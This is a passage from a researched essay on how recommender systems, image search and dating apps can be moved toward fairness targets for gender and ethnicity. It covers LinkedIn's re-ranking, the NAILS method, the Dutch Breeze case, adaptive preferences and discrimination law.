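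The effect was much larger when people knew almost nothing about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans pictures of obscure occupations such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). Beforehand, most people thought a man was more likely to do each job. After seeing pictures in which 90% of the workers were men, 31% of answers named a woman as more likely, compared with 58% after an even mix. People who had seen the even mix were also more likely to choose a female applicant over a male one. In a second experiment, pictures in which 70% of the workers were women made people more likely to think of the job as a woman's. But the choices were hypothetical and came straight after the pictures, and participants had little else to go on.

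In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans search for occupations in either Google Images or Google News, or search for unrelated things such as apples. People who had searched for pictures of occupations associated occupations with one sex more strongly than either of the other groups did, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). This modest effect came from a single session. The experiment shows that pictures can strengthen stereotypes more than text does, but it did not test the effect of a balanced set of pictures.

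The experiments are a reason to hold a search engine partly responsible for what people learn from its pictures, especially about unfamiliar jobs. They do not show that fairer pictures would change anyone's career. Kay and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure might shift beliefs further over time, which is plausible, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

People who want search results to mirror the workforce and people who want a fairer picture should often agree on the first step, because search results often exaggerate the workforce's imbalance. Across 685 occupations, Guilbeault and colleagues found that men made up an average of 57.5% of the people in Google's pictures and 54% of the workers in official figures. When the pictures overstate men's share of a male-dominated job, both goals call for showing more women. But *Demographic Disparities in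 AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (2026) found that men were 64% of the eye doctors in search results and 73% of those in the United States, so matching the workforce exactly would mean showing fewer women.

Beyond that first step, the better target depends on what the pictures are for. Someone who wants to know who does a job has a good claim to an accurate answer. If a tenth of the workers are women, showing an even mix could lead people to think the barriers had gone. Someone making a careers leaflet for children wants examples of who could do the job, and an even mix doesn't mislead anyone about that.

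Most users seem to want AI-generated pictures to show roughly the mix of men and women they believe exists in reality. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked 719 Americans to estimate the mix in six categories, such as nurses and chief executives, and then to choose the most appropriate mix for pictures of one of them. About 26% chose exactly the mix they had estimated, 14% wanted only the more common sex, and only 5% chose equal numbers. For chief executives, people wanted the share of men in the pictures to be about 14 percentage points lower than they had estimated. Women and men gave similar answers. Richter and colleagues accept that these preferences don't settle what is ethically right. The preferences also depend on people's beliefs about the workforce, which the pictures themselves can influence.

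AI image generators already differ widely in the share of men they show in the same job. According to *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025), men are 73% of hospital chief executives in the United States, but 100% of those in DALL-E's pictures and 68% of those in Imagen's. Men are 9% of chief nursing officers, but 46% of those in DALL-E's pictures and 38% of those in Imagen's.

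Pictures can show each group in the right proportion and still be unfair in other ways. Kay and colleagues noticed that many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised and almost certainly did not show real builders. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although American census data show no systematic age gap between working women and men.

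The case for mirroring the workforce is much weaker on the recruiting site. Recruiters don't read a list of candidates as a statistic about the profession, so a list with a higher share of women than the workforce does not deceive them. The list affects who gets a chance at a job, and the candidates on it can fairly ask why past clicks should decide that.

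## How is a recommender moved to a chosen target, and what does that cost?

Suppose the recruiting site has decided to give women 30% of the exposure, but its model gives them 15%. The site's engineers can change the model's training data, its training objective, or the final list of recommendations.

Changing the data means finding better records or correcting the labels. In the health-care case, a label based partly on illness replaced one based on cost. Changing the data is the best remedy when a bad label caused the gap, because it also improves the predictions. But the engineers can't tell in advance what share a retrained model will give women, and it may not be 30%.

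Changing the objective usually means adding a penalty during training:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × distance from the target

The number λ sets how much accuracy the engineers will give up for a closer match to the target. But a site that changes its target has to retrain the whole model. In *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation*, Li, Cheng and colleagues avoid this by freezing the main model and training a small add-on that raises or lowers each score. Only the add-on needs retraining when the target changes.

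One way to move a recommender to a target is to re-rank its output and leave the model unchanged. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) gives LinkedIn's practical reasons for choosing this approach. The same re-ranking step works with any model and is easier to add than a new training procedure. It can also run after business rules, such as removing candidates who already work at the recruiter's company, which might undo a correction made earlier. However, this kind of re-ranking requires knowing or guessing each candidate's sex, and the model still produces the same skewed scores.

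### Multiplying and renormalising

A simple way to correct the output is NAILS, which Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*. Let p(i | u) be the model's probability that user u will choose item i. Let p(c) be the share of all these probabilities that currently goes to category c, and t(c) the target share. The method assumes that only the categories' shares should change, and that the mix of users and items within each category should stay the same. Every pairing of a user with an item in category c then becomes more or less probable by the same factor:

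new p(i, u) = p(i, u) × t(c) / p(c)

After this step, a user's probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the method divides them by their new total, Z(u):

new p(i | u) = p(i | u) × [t(c) / p(c)] / Z(u)

On the recruiting site, the weight is 0.30/0.15 = 2 for women and 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.824 for men. Suppose two recruiters search equally often, and their lists currently give women 10% and 20%.

| | First recruiter | Second recruiter | Average |
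|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share before | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Women's share × 2 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Men's share × 0.824 | 0.741 | 0.659 | 0.700 |
| New total, Z | 0.941 | 1.059 | 1.000 |
| Women's share after dividing by Z | 21.3% | 37.8% | 29.5% |

The average falls short of 30% because of the last step. Before that step, women have exactly 0.300 of the total, but only because the second recruiter is weighted slightly more than the first (1.059 against 0.941). The site can't make one recruiter search more often than the other, so the last step weights them equally again, and women lose part of the gain.

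The shortfall is larger when users differ more. If the two lists had started at 0% and 30%, they would end at 0% and 51%, an average of 25.5%. The first list would stay at 0% because doubling zero gives zero. In the original case, the site could close the gap by raising the women's weight to about 2.05. Kruse and colleagues accept the approximation and add a setting that mixes the corrected probabilities with the original ones.

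These figures are shares of probability. They equal shares of exposure if the site fills a single featured place at random according to the new probabilities. If the site instead sorts profiles by those probabilities, a woman overtakes a man only if her original probability was more than 41% of his (0.824/2). Women's share of the top ten could then be well above or below 30%.

### A test on Danish news

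Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, covering more than a million readers and 125,000 articles. They tried two targets for the ten articles recommended to each reader. The editorial target matched the mix of categories in the editor-curated lists of available articles. The uniform target gave every category the same share.

They compared NAILS with CaliRec, a method that builds a list one item at a time, weighing predicted interest against closeness to a target. Harald Steck designed CaliRec in 2018 to match each user's own history, so that someone who watches 80% romance and 20% action still gets some action films. Here they used it to match the newspaper's targets. The table shows the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each reader's ten articles and the target, before correction and at each method's best setting. A lower value means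 a closer match.

| Method | Editorial, before | Editorial, best | Uniform, before | Uniform, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAILS, ten most probable articles | 3.80 | 3.42 | 4.87 | 3.16 |
| NAILS, articles drawn at random by probability | 2.06 | 2.03 | 3.89 | 2.51 |
| CaliRec | 3.80 | 0.50 | 4.87 | 0.03 |

CaliRec does much better on this measure, which it directly minimises. But when the researchers pooled all readers' recommendations, NAILS came closer to the editorial target, and CaliRec came closer only to the uniform target. NAILS lets a sports fan's list stay mostly sport while the overall mix shifts.

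That may suit a newspaper, but it is riskier in recruitment. If women got 50% of the exposure in searches for junior engineers and 10% in an equal number of searches for senior ones, the site would meet its 30% target even though women got little exposure for the senior jobs. It should therefore check different kinds of job separately.

Kruse and colleagues measured ranking quality by how reliably each method ranked articles that readers had clicked above those they had not. Moving towards the editorial mix improved ranking quality slightly for both methods, and NAILS did a little better than CaliRec. Moving towards equal shares generally made it worse, as might be expected given that opinion pieces made up 3% of the articles in the data and entertainment 23%.

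The test was offline and used clicks that readers had already made on other lists, so it can't show how they would respond to the new lists. Kruse and colleagues leave the study of live and long-term effects to future work.

### LinkedIn's re-ranking of candidates

LinkedIn has tested a correction on real recruiters. The company had earlier found that its algorithms referred more men than women for open jobs, according to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021). The algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply or to answer a recruiter, and men often pursue new jobs more aggressively than women.

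LinkedIn chose to make the results of recruiters' searches match the gender mix of everyone who meets the search criteria. In an example from Recruiter's *LinkedIn launches new tools and upgrades products* (2018), a search matches 6,500 engineers, 40% of them women, so each page of results should be 40% women.

The algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. If a group's target share is p, the number of its members among the first k names should be between p × k rounded down and p × k rounded up. When a group is about to fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining candidate gets the next place. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring candidate from any group that is still below its maximum. With a 30% target for women, the first four names include at least one woman, the first seven at least two and the first ten at least three. The method always meets these minimums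 with up to three groups, but it can fail with four or more, for instance if a company combines gender with age.

This target sets women's share of the names rather than their share of the exposure. If the remaining men always score higher than the remaining women, the women land in places 4, 7 and 10. They then make up 30% of the first ten names but get 23% of the exposure, using the earlier formula of 1/log₂(1 + j) for position j.

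In 2018, LinkedIn ran a three-week test with hundreds of thousands of users, half of whom saw re-ranked results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the first 100 results, the more under-represented gender had on average about 77% of its target share without re-ranking and 99% with it. Re-ranking did not significantly change how many messages recruiters sent or how many of those messages got a positive answer, so LinkedIn extended it to all users. This is good evidence that re-ranking did recruiters little harm. But the message counts combine all candidates, so they don't show whether women received more messages.

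LinkedIn later added tools to address the candidate pool itself. Its Diversity Nudges alert recruiters when search results are lopsided and suggest ways to widen the search, according to LinkedIn's *Improve Gender Representation in Your Candidate Pools with These Diversity Features*. LinkedIn's Jennifer Shappley told Fortune in 2022 that women tend to list soft skills on their profiles while men lean towards technical ones. A search for technical terms could therefore miss qualified women, and re-ranking the results can't add them.

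LinkedIn has also changed how it describes fairness. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) use a version of predictive parity as the default for ranking people, so that people with the same score should do equally well whatever their group. This can help women. In LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" feature, for example, women formed more connections than men with the same score, which meant the feature had been underrating them. But Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues admit that this default can preserve the status quo, which they call "a conscious choice". They now class representative ranking as a separate measure for making the product more equitable.

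An outside audit suggests that LinkedIn probably still re-ranks by gender, though less effectively at the top of the list. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, collected results for about 26,000 candidates and inferred their gender mainly from first names. In nearly every job-specific search, women were under-represented in the first 25 places, but the gap had almost vanished by around the 100th. DetGreedy could cause a little of the early gap by placing women as low as its limits allow. Women were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 and top 50 from one day to the next. The audit used a cheaper version of the product that shows only people within three connections of the searcher, so full subscribers may see different results.

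### Who pays for the change?

In the NAILS example of a recruiting site, men lose 12.5% of their exposure in the first recruiter's lists and 22% in the second's. The larger loss falls on men in the field where women were already more visible, which is hard to defend as fair to those men.

Recruiters may also get less suitable lists. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg examine when this loss is large. They measure each user's benefit as a fraction of what the user would get from their best match, and each item's benefit as a fraction of what it would get if the system recommended it to everyone. Their "price of fairness" is how much the worst-off user loses when the system does as much as possible for the worst-off item.

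If a hiring site has two engineers to recommend and half the recruiters prefer each one, it can show every recruiter their favourite and both engineers do well. But if all the recruiters strongly prefer the same engineer, any exposure for the other means worse recommendations for recruiters. Greenwood and colleagues prove more generally that, when there are two types of user with opposite tastes, spreading exposure across items hurts users least if the types are equally common, and hurts them more as one type comes to dominate.

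They then built a recommender for computer-science preprints, using authors' earlier papers to estimate their interests. Without a guaranteed minimum benefit for each paper, over 47% of papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of being recommended to anyone. Guaranteeing every paper up to about 90% of the highest achievable minimum reduced readers' benefit fairly little on average, but the last 10% reduced it much more. The loss was also larger among readers with similar interests. These results assume that each reader sees one recommendation and that similarity between texts is a good measure of benefit.

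Greenwood and colleagues conclude that a platform should apply such guarantees to the whole market instead of to each part of it, because the guarantees worsen recommendations less when users' tastes vary. On the recruiting site, this conflicts with checking junior and senior jobs separately. The separate checks still seem worth a further loss in recommendation quality, because a woman qualified for a senior job gains little from other women's exposure in junior searches.

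A platform that knows nothing about a new user may assume that they have average tastes, which makes their preferences look weak. An algorithm that has to show unpopular items to someone will then put them in that user's list, where they seem to do the least harm. In theory, new users can lose almost all the benefit they could have had. In the preprint experiment, however, the guarantee did not make things worse for them on average, because their recommendations were already poor.

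### After the first correction

The new lists change the data for the next round. If recruiters click on women and men at the same rate, a model retrained on their clicks may give women a 30% share even without the weights. The site must then update its weights, because keeping the old ones would raise women's share to 51%.

If recruiters still click on women only 0.6 times as often as on men, women's share of clicks will fall back to 20%. A model that reproduces that share needs new weights of 1.5 for women and 0.875 for men, so the site has to keep correcting the list for as long as the recruiters' habit lasts.

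Research on the long-term effects of fairness rules has found mixed results. Behzad and colleagues cite a 2018 labour market model by Hu and Chen in which a short-term fairness rule led to lasting fairness. They also cite simulations by Akpinar and colleagues (2022) of systems that suggest new connections. In these simulations, common rules for equalising exposure looked fair in aggregate, but minority groups' networks kept shrinking relative to those of other groups because people with many connections kept gaining more.

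Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues propose using a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to show people who may be qualified but about whom the model has too little data. When these people do well, their results enter the training data, and the model learns to recommend them outside those sessions. This could make up for missing data, but if recruiters are prejudiced, the model will learn the same prejudice from their responses. A stable 70/30 split would also be hard to interpret, since it might reflect either a real difference or a model that can't learn from the new cases.

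### From exposure to a job

Equal exposure does not guarantee equal attention. SocialTalent, summarising a LinkedIn report, says that recruiters are 13% less likely to view a woman than a man who appears in their search results. Once recruiters have viewed a profile, the difference in how often they message women and men is only 3%. If both gaps disadvantage women, then women who get 30% of the exposure receive about 27% of the messages.

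People's reactions to a balanced list also vary by occupation. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, cite an experiment in which balancing the candidates removed gender bias in some professions but not in others, where people's preferences were stronger. Their own study covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can use an algorithm's suggestions or search for candidates themselves. Names, photographs and gender are hidden. The recruiters' own lists were fairer than the algorithm's, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the suggestions and then searched for more people. However, recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly according to how difficult the vacancy seemed, so differences between the vacancies may explain some of the difference in fairness.

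Jobindex does not know which candidates got jobs, and platforms often don't record the outcome they want to achieve. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a job recommender whose ultimate goal is confirmed hires but whose models predict views, clicks and applications. The system combines these predictions using weights, which are usually the same for everyone. Even if each model is fair, the whole system can serve one group of job seekers worse, for example if that group cares more about jobs that fit its background and the weights favour jobs that attract clicks. Meta's Variance Reduction System likewise adjusts who sees certain advertisements, not who gets the job.

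Hsu and colleagues also warn about the retrieval stage, a quick first search that cuts millions of items to a few hundred or thousand before the main models score them. They study what job seekers see, but the same problem can arise when recruiters search for people. Suppose 30% of qualified engineers are women, but the first search returns a pool that is only 10% women. If the site takes its target from that pool, as LinkedIn does from the people who match a search, a list with 10% women will count as perfectly representative.

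A percentage can improve without helping anyone. If recruiters contact 75 men and 25 women one month, and 50 men and 25 women the next, women's share rises from 25% to 33% although the number of women contacted hasn't changed. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues therefore recommend tracking counts as well as percentages. The recruiting site could also ask candidates a few months later whether they got a job, though it would have to allow for the many who don't reply. At Jobindex, 71% of the people recruiters contacted never answered.

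## What if users' own preferences carry the injustice?

The recruiting site can correct for recruiters who overlook qualified women, because nobody has a right to hire in that way. But most people think we may choose romantic partners as we like, without giving reasons, even if our choices together leave some groups with fewer chances. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, faced this problem and asked an official body what it was allowed to do.

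### The Breeze case

Breeze, a Dutch dating app founded in 2020 by graduates of Delft University of Technology, has about 30,000 active users a month. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that the app shows each user only a few profiles a day. Two users who like each other cannot chat. Instead, Breeze charges them for the match and prompts them to arrange a date. On many other apps, people can reject suggestions until they find someone they like, but Breeze's users depend on the few profiles its algorithm picks. The algorithm learns from profile texts and past likes. It has no access to photographs, and Breeze does not ask users about their ethnicity.

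Some Breeze users complained in a survey that their suggestions were not ethnically diverse enough. Breeze then checked the app and concluded that it was probably showing dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned users, who are the large majority. ("Dark-skinned" is shorthand here, since the case also covered users of non-Dutch origin.) Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a state-funded but independent body that assesses cases of possible discrimination, whether it could change the algorithm to promote diversity. It also asked whether it could go beyond compensating for discrimination and raise dark-skinned users' chances of a match, even if that looked like favouring them.

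In September 2023, the Institute answered that users may prefer partners of a particular ethnicity, but Breeze may not amplify those preferences. It found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity. But the algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users by showing them less often, which the Institute classed as indirect discrimination. Breeze had offered no justification, so it had to remove the effect. The Institute did not regard this as positive discrimination, because dark-skinned users would then appear "'only' as often as the other users" (translation from Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*).

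The opinion is advisory, and it rests on facts that nobody had measured. The Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions that people tend to prefer their own ethnicity and that its algorithm favours profiles with a high chance of a match. European research by Potârcă and Mills makes the first assumption plausible, but nobody has published a statistical test of what the algorithm does. A year later, in the talk *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)*, Crul (2024), a data analyst at the company, still said only that the system "may be" discriminating.

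The duty to correct is also less firm than it sounds, because the Institute did not examine whether Breeze could have justified the effect. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have done so by showing that matching people is a legitimate aim and that no workable alternative would do less harm.

### May an app reproduce a preference it does not amplify?

The Institute left this question open. An invented dating app with 90 light-skinned users and 10 dark-skinned ones shows why the answer matters. Everyone likes 30% of the profiles from their own group and 20% of those from the other, so neither group is more biased than the other. If the app showed profiles at random, 29% of viewers would like the average light-skinned person and 21% would like the average dark-skinned person, because most viewers are light-skinned. A date requires both people to like each other, which widens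 the gap in relative terms. The chance of a mutual like is 9% within a group (0.3 × 0.3) and 4% across groups (0.2 × 0.2), which averages 8.5% for light-skinned users and 4.5% for dark-skinned ones.

| What the app shows | Average exposure of a dark-skinned user, if a light-skinned user's is 1 | Dark-skinned share of the profiles light-skinned users see |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles at random | 1.00 | 10% |
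| Profiles in proportion to this viewer's chance of a match | 0.60 | 5% |
| Profiles in proportion to their average chance of a match | 0.53 | 6% |
| Only the profiles with the highest average chance | 0 | 0% |
| Only this viewer's likeliest matches | 1.00 | 0% |

An app that shows profiles in proportion to each viewer's own chance of a match arguably just passes on users' preferences, but dark-skinned people appear 40% less often. Reproducing preferences is not enough if the Institute's opinion requires that they appear as often as everyone else. That is probably the better reading, because the Institute found a disadvantage in how often people appear, whatever the reason.

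It is unclear what counts as amplifying a disparity, because likes and matches give different baselines. When profiles are recommended at random, dark-skinned users get 0.72 times as many likes as light-skinned users and 0.53 times as many matches. An app that gives dark-skinned users 0.53 times the exposure therefore amplifies the disparity in likes but only reproduces the disparity in matches.

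The last row is the most awkward for the Institute's test. Everyone sees only their own group, which takes a mild preference to its extreme, yet both groups get equal exposure. The users who complained about a lack of diversity would see even less of it. The row also shows that Breeze's reasoning is missing a step. A preference for one's own group does not by itself make a personalised algorithm show a minority less often. That happens if the algorithm favours people who are popular with users in general, or if the minority also leans towards the majority. There is some evidence for the second condition, since Potârcă and Mills found that dark-skinned people were more likely to state a preference for light-skinned people than for other ethnicities outside their own.

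### Where each definition strains

Demographic parity requires that the average dark-skinned user appear as often as the average light-skinned one. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider this appropriate for dating, where both groups have an equal right to be seen, but warn that users may wait longer for a match. In the invented app, most of the added wait falls on the minority. Showing users random profiles instead of their most likely matches lowers the chance of a match per profile from 9% to 8.5% for light-skinned users and from 9% to 4.5% for dark-skinned users. Groups may also use the app differently. If members of one minority usually settle down after a single date and then leave, the app will show them less often than a minority whose members like to date around, and it is hard to see who this harms.

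Parity conditional on activity deals with that case by comparing only people who use the app equally often. But how the app treats people can affect how often they use it. Suppose dark-skinned users get half as many matches, get discouraged and open the app half as often. A comparison of equally active users could then show no disparity. Adding more conditions, such as height and income, soon leaves too few people to compare.

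Exposure in proportion to merit, which de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius call equity, fits dating worst. Promoting a popular book more than an unpopular one seems fair, but treating popularity as merit on a dating app implies that some ethnic groups deserve more attention than others. A defender could say that a match score only predicts whether two people will get on. That is a reasonable defence when the prediction is about those two people, but not when the score reflects general popularity, because other users' preferences would still lead the app to show few dark-skinned people to a viewer with no ethnic preference.

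A causal model could in principle separate these effects by letting inactivity lower a person's exposure while removing the influence of other users' prejudice. Breeze would need to know a good deal about its users to build one.

### Measuring a gap without recording ethnicity

Breeze cannot easily find out whether it has met any of these standards. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in principle prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin. Users can explicitly consent, but those who do may differ from those who don't. A survey will exaggerate the gap if people who feel overlooked are the most eager to answer, and understate it if they have already left the app.

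When de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote, the EU's AI Act allowed developers to use such data to correct bias only in "high-risk" systems, which do not include dating apps. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It adds an Article 4a on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that this permission now extends beyond high-risk systems. Breeze may therefore be able to use such data, but the conditions are strict. DLA Piper notes that providers of high-risk systems must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Even with permission, Breeze would have to ask its users for the data or guess it from their names and photographs, which many of them would resent.

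Alternatively, a body that already holds the data could make the comparison. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study commissioned by the Institute, mentions DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, whose fraud checks fell disproportionately on students with a non-European migration background. Investigators established this with group totals from the national statistics office, so DUO did not need to record anyone's origin. But a small private company may not get such help, and country of birth is only a rough guide to skin colour. Fake test profiles would avoid the privacy problem, but on Breeze they could lead real people to expect a date with someone who doesn't exist.

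### Reducing popularity bias instead

Breeze can check for one likely cause, popularity bias, without any ethnicity data. A recommender with this bias shows popular items even more than their popularity warrants. Breeze could compare how often each profile appears with how often people like it when they see it. If a profile gets 10% more likes per viewing than another but twice the exposure, the algorithm is amplifying the difference in popularity.

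De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Breeze remove this bias, which would also remove whatever part of the ethnic gap it causes. Weerts likewise recommends finding the cause of a disparity over forcing a statistic to meet a target. None of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector used the standard "debiasing" methods. In the invented app, showing profiles in proportion to their popularity, instead of showing only the most popular ones, would raise dark-skinned users' relative exposure from 0 to 0.53. The rest of the gap comes from users' preferences and would remain.

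A proposal by Pizzato and Silvestrini (2011) could also close the rest of the gap. They would make every recommendation mutual, so if the app shows Anna to Ben, it also shows Ben to Anna. If everyone gets five suggestions a day, everyone also appears to five people a day. This gives all active users equal exposure, and Breeze would not need to know anyone's ethnicity. However, the app could still pair people only within their own group. Xia and colleagues (2019) go further and give priority to users with a low estimated chance of a match. That would help people the algorithm has neglected, though other users might see more profiles that don't suit them.

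Neither method has a track record on an app like Breeze, and most research on popularity bias concerns films and news. Dating may be an easier case. A million people can enjoy the same film, but a popular user can go on only so many dates, so some of the attention they receive benefits nobody.

Changing who appears in the lists can't do much about who joins the app. If a tenth of users are dark-skinned, a random daily list of five profiles will include one only about every other day. Breeze used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have put off Muslims who don't drink. It now also lets couples choose their own place. Changes like that, or advertising to people missing from the app, might do more for diversity than any re-ranking.

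### Can people's wants be a product of injustice?

A supporter of the fully separated app could say that it gives everyone the best chance of a date with someone they like, and gives both groups the same chance. If people's preferences deserve respect, what is wrong with that? One answer comes from the philosophy of adaptive preferences, which are preferences people form by adjusting to limited or unfair options. The argument, assembled from several writers, goes like this:

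1. People often stop wanting what they think they can't have.
2. When injustice limits their options, it therefore shapes their wants too.
3. Wants shaped in this way are poor evidence of what is good for people, or of what they would choose if their options were fair.
4. So a system can give people what they want and still serve them badly.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes how people can unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately choosing to be content with what one has, and from learning. Someone who has tasted grapes and dislikes them will not change their mind when the grapes come within reach, but the fox might. A dating app could produce the same effect. A dark-skinned man who likes light-skinned women's profiles for a year and never gets a match may stop bothering,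 and the algorithm will then record that he prefers his own group.

Kevin Lewis found something similar in data from the American site OkCupid, in *The Limits of Racial Prejudice* (2013). Users who replied to a message from someone of another race then started more than twice as many interracial conversations as they otherwise would have, though the effect faded within about a week. Lewis suggests that people hold back partly because they expect rejection. The study was observational, and people who reply may already be more open than others. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat every like as a fixed preference.

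The second premise draws mostly on the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen discusses a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were a notably deprived group. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for less pay, and did not protest because she thought that was how things were. These cases show that people can get used to very bad treatment. They are much more extreme than a mild preference on a dating app, and they concern expectations and complaints as much as wants.

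The third premise is the most disputed. We all adapt our wants to our circumstances. A man who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and comes to love gardening has probably done himself a favour. Elster objects to the process, because a want that formed without our noticing is not fully our own. Nussbaum focuses more on whether people have come to accept the lack of something everyone should be able to have, such as health, education or the ability to form relationships without humiliation. Nussbaum's version deals better with the gardener, but it requires a view of what everyone should have, which people disagree about.

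The argument also applies to only some users in the Breeze case. It gives us a reason to doubt the recorded preferences of dark-skinned users who have given up on part of the app. Light-skinned users who like light-skinned people have not been short of options, so their preferences are not adaptive in this sense, even if prejudice shaped them. The reason not to defer to those preferences completely is their effect on other people.

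### The charge of paternalism

It is paternalistic to override people's wishes for their own good. Uma Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) warns against treating people in unfair circumstances as dupes. Narayan describes women in a religious community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and wear the veil. Many dislike parts of this, but they also know it brings them standing and security, and they are making the best bargain they can. Likewise, a dark-skinned woman who avoids light-skinned men because earlier dates made racist remarks has information that a dating app's algorithm lacks. If the app "corrected" her recommendations, it would replace her judgement with a worse one.

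Nussbaum replies that justice requires giving people real opportunities, not making people take them. A recommender can follow this by adding profiles while leaving users free to reject them. This is a good answer when there is room for more profiles, but Breeze shows only a handful a day, so each addition displaces someone else.

A better reply for Breeze is that much of the correction isn't paternalistic. If the app shows a light-skinned man more dark-skinned women, it does so mainly for the women's sake. He may object that the app burdens him to help strangers, but not that it claims to know what is good for him. Nobody has a right to his affection, and he can still say no. The charge of paternalism is stronger when the app changes the lists of dark-skinned users, who in the invented example lose half of their chances if the app mixes everyone at random. A setting that lets each user choose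 how varied their suggestions are would respect such differences without the app needing to know who belongs to which group.

### May a recommender try to change tastes?

Recommenders probably influence tastes already. The philosophical article *Dating through the filters* argues that collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, tends to group daters by race, make their behaviour more alike and worsen existing bias. Some companies may go further than Breeze's algorithm. Time reports that patents filed by Match Group, which owns Tinder, OkCupid and Hinge, suggest that its algorithms select on hair colour, eye colour and ethnicity. However, a patent does not prove that a company uses the method.

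In *Debiasing Desire* (2018), Jevan Hutson, Jessie Taft, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy argue that race filters and same-race matching on dating apps reinforce social divisions, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Dating apps can do more to fight racial bias and discrimination*. Their suggestions for designers range from posting messages that encourage inclusiveness to rethinking how people search. Hornet, a gay dating app, bars users from mentioning racial preferences in their profiles. The Japanese app 9Monsters sorts users into types of fictional monster, which might draw attention away from ethnicity.

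These measures influence people in different ways, and some are easier to defend than others. An app widens users' options when it shows them real people they would not otherwise have seen. It nudges when it changes how options are presented without removing any, for instance by moving a race filter from the front page to a settings menu. It manipulates when it influences users by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness.

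OkCupid once deceived some users by telling them they were highly compatible with people its algorithm considered bad matches. These users were more likely to have successful interactions than when they knew the real score. An app could promote interracial dating the same way, and it might well work, but the app would be lying about something people care about deeply. A useful check is whether a measure would still work if the app told users exactly what it was doing. A false compatibility score would not, but a more varied list easily would, and most nudges probably would too.

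It is uncertain whether wider lists would change anyone's tastes. In *Mere Exposure and Racial Prejudice* (2008), Zebrowitz, White and Wieneke found that white participants liked new Asian faces more after briefly seeing other Asian faces. A second experiment found the same with Black faces that appeared too quickly for people to notice. But liking a face in a laboratory is much weaker than wanting to date someone, and the researchers measured liking straight afterwards, so the effect may not last.

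Some people will object to an app shaping desire at all. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *Dating through the filters* includes the suggestion that intimate preferences should perhaps not be under algorithmic control. This objection applies equally to algorithms that narrow people's choices and those that widen them, so it isn't a reason to leave Breeze as it was. It does favour a modest target, such as equal exposure and reasonably mixed lists, because Breeze can then stop once people have had the chance to see each other. If it aimed instead for both groups to receive equal numbers of likes, it would have a reason to keep pressing users until their tastes changed.

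## Which targets does discrimination law require, allow or forbid?

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told Breeze to stop showing dark-skinned users less often than others, which comes close to naming a target. Most discrimination rulings are less specific. Courts and regulators decide whether a result or remedy is unlawful, and the company has to work out which targets are still lawful. Meta, which owns Facebook, has to do this for its job advertisements in Europe, but in the United States it agreed to numerical goals for housing advertisements.

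### Who sees an advertisement for a mechanic?

For *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook and asked only that they go to adults who lived in a given country or had recently been there. It used a campaign objective that sends advertisements to the users Facebook considers most likely to click on the link, so Meta's algorithm picked the audience.

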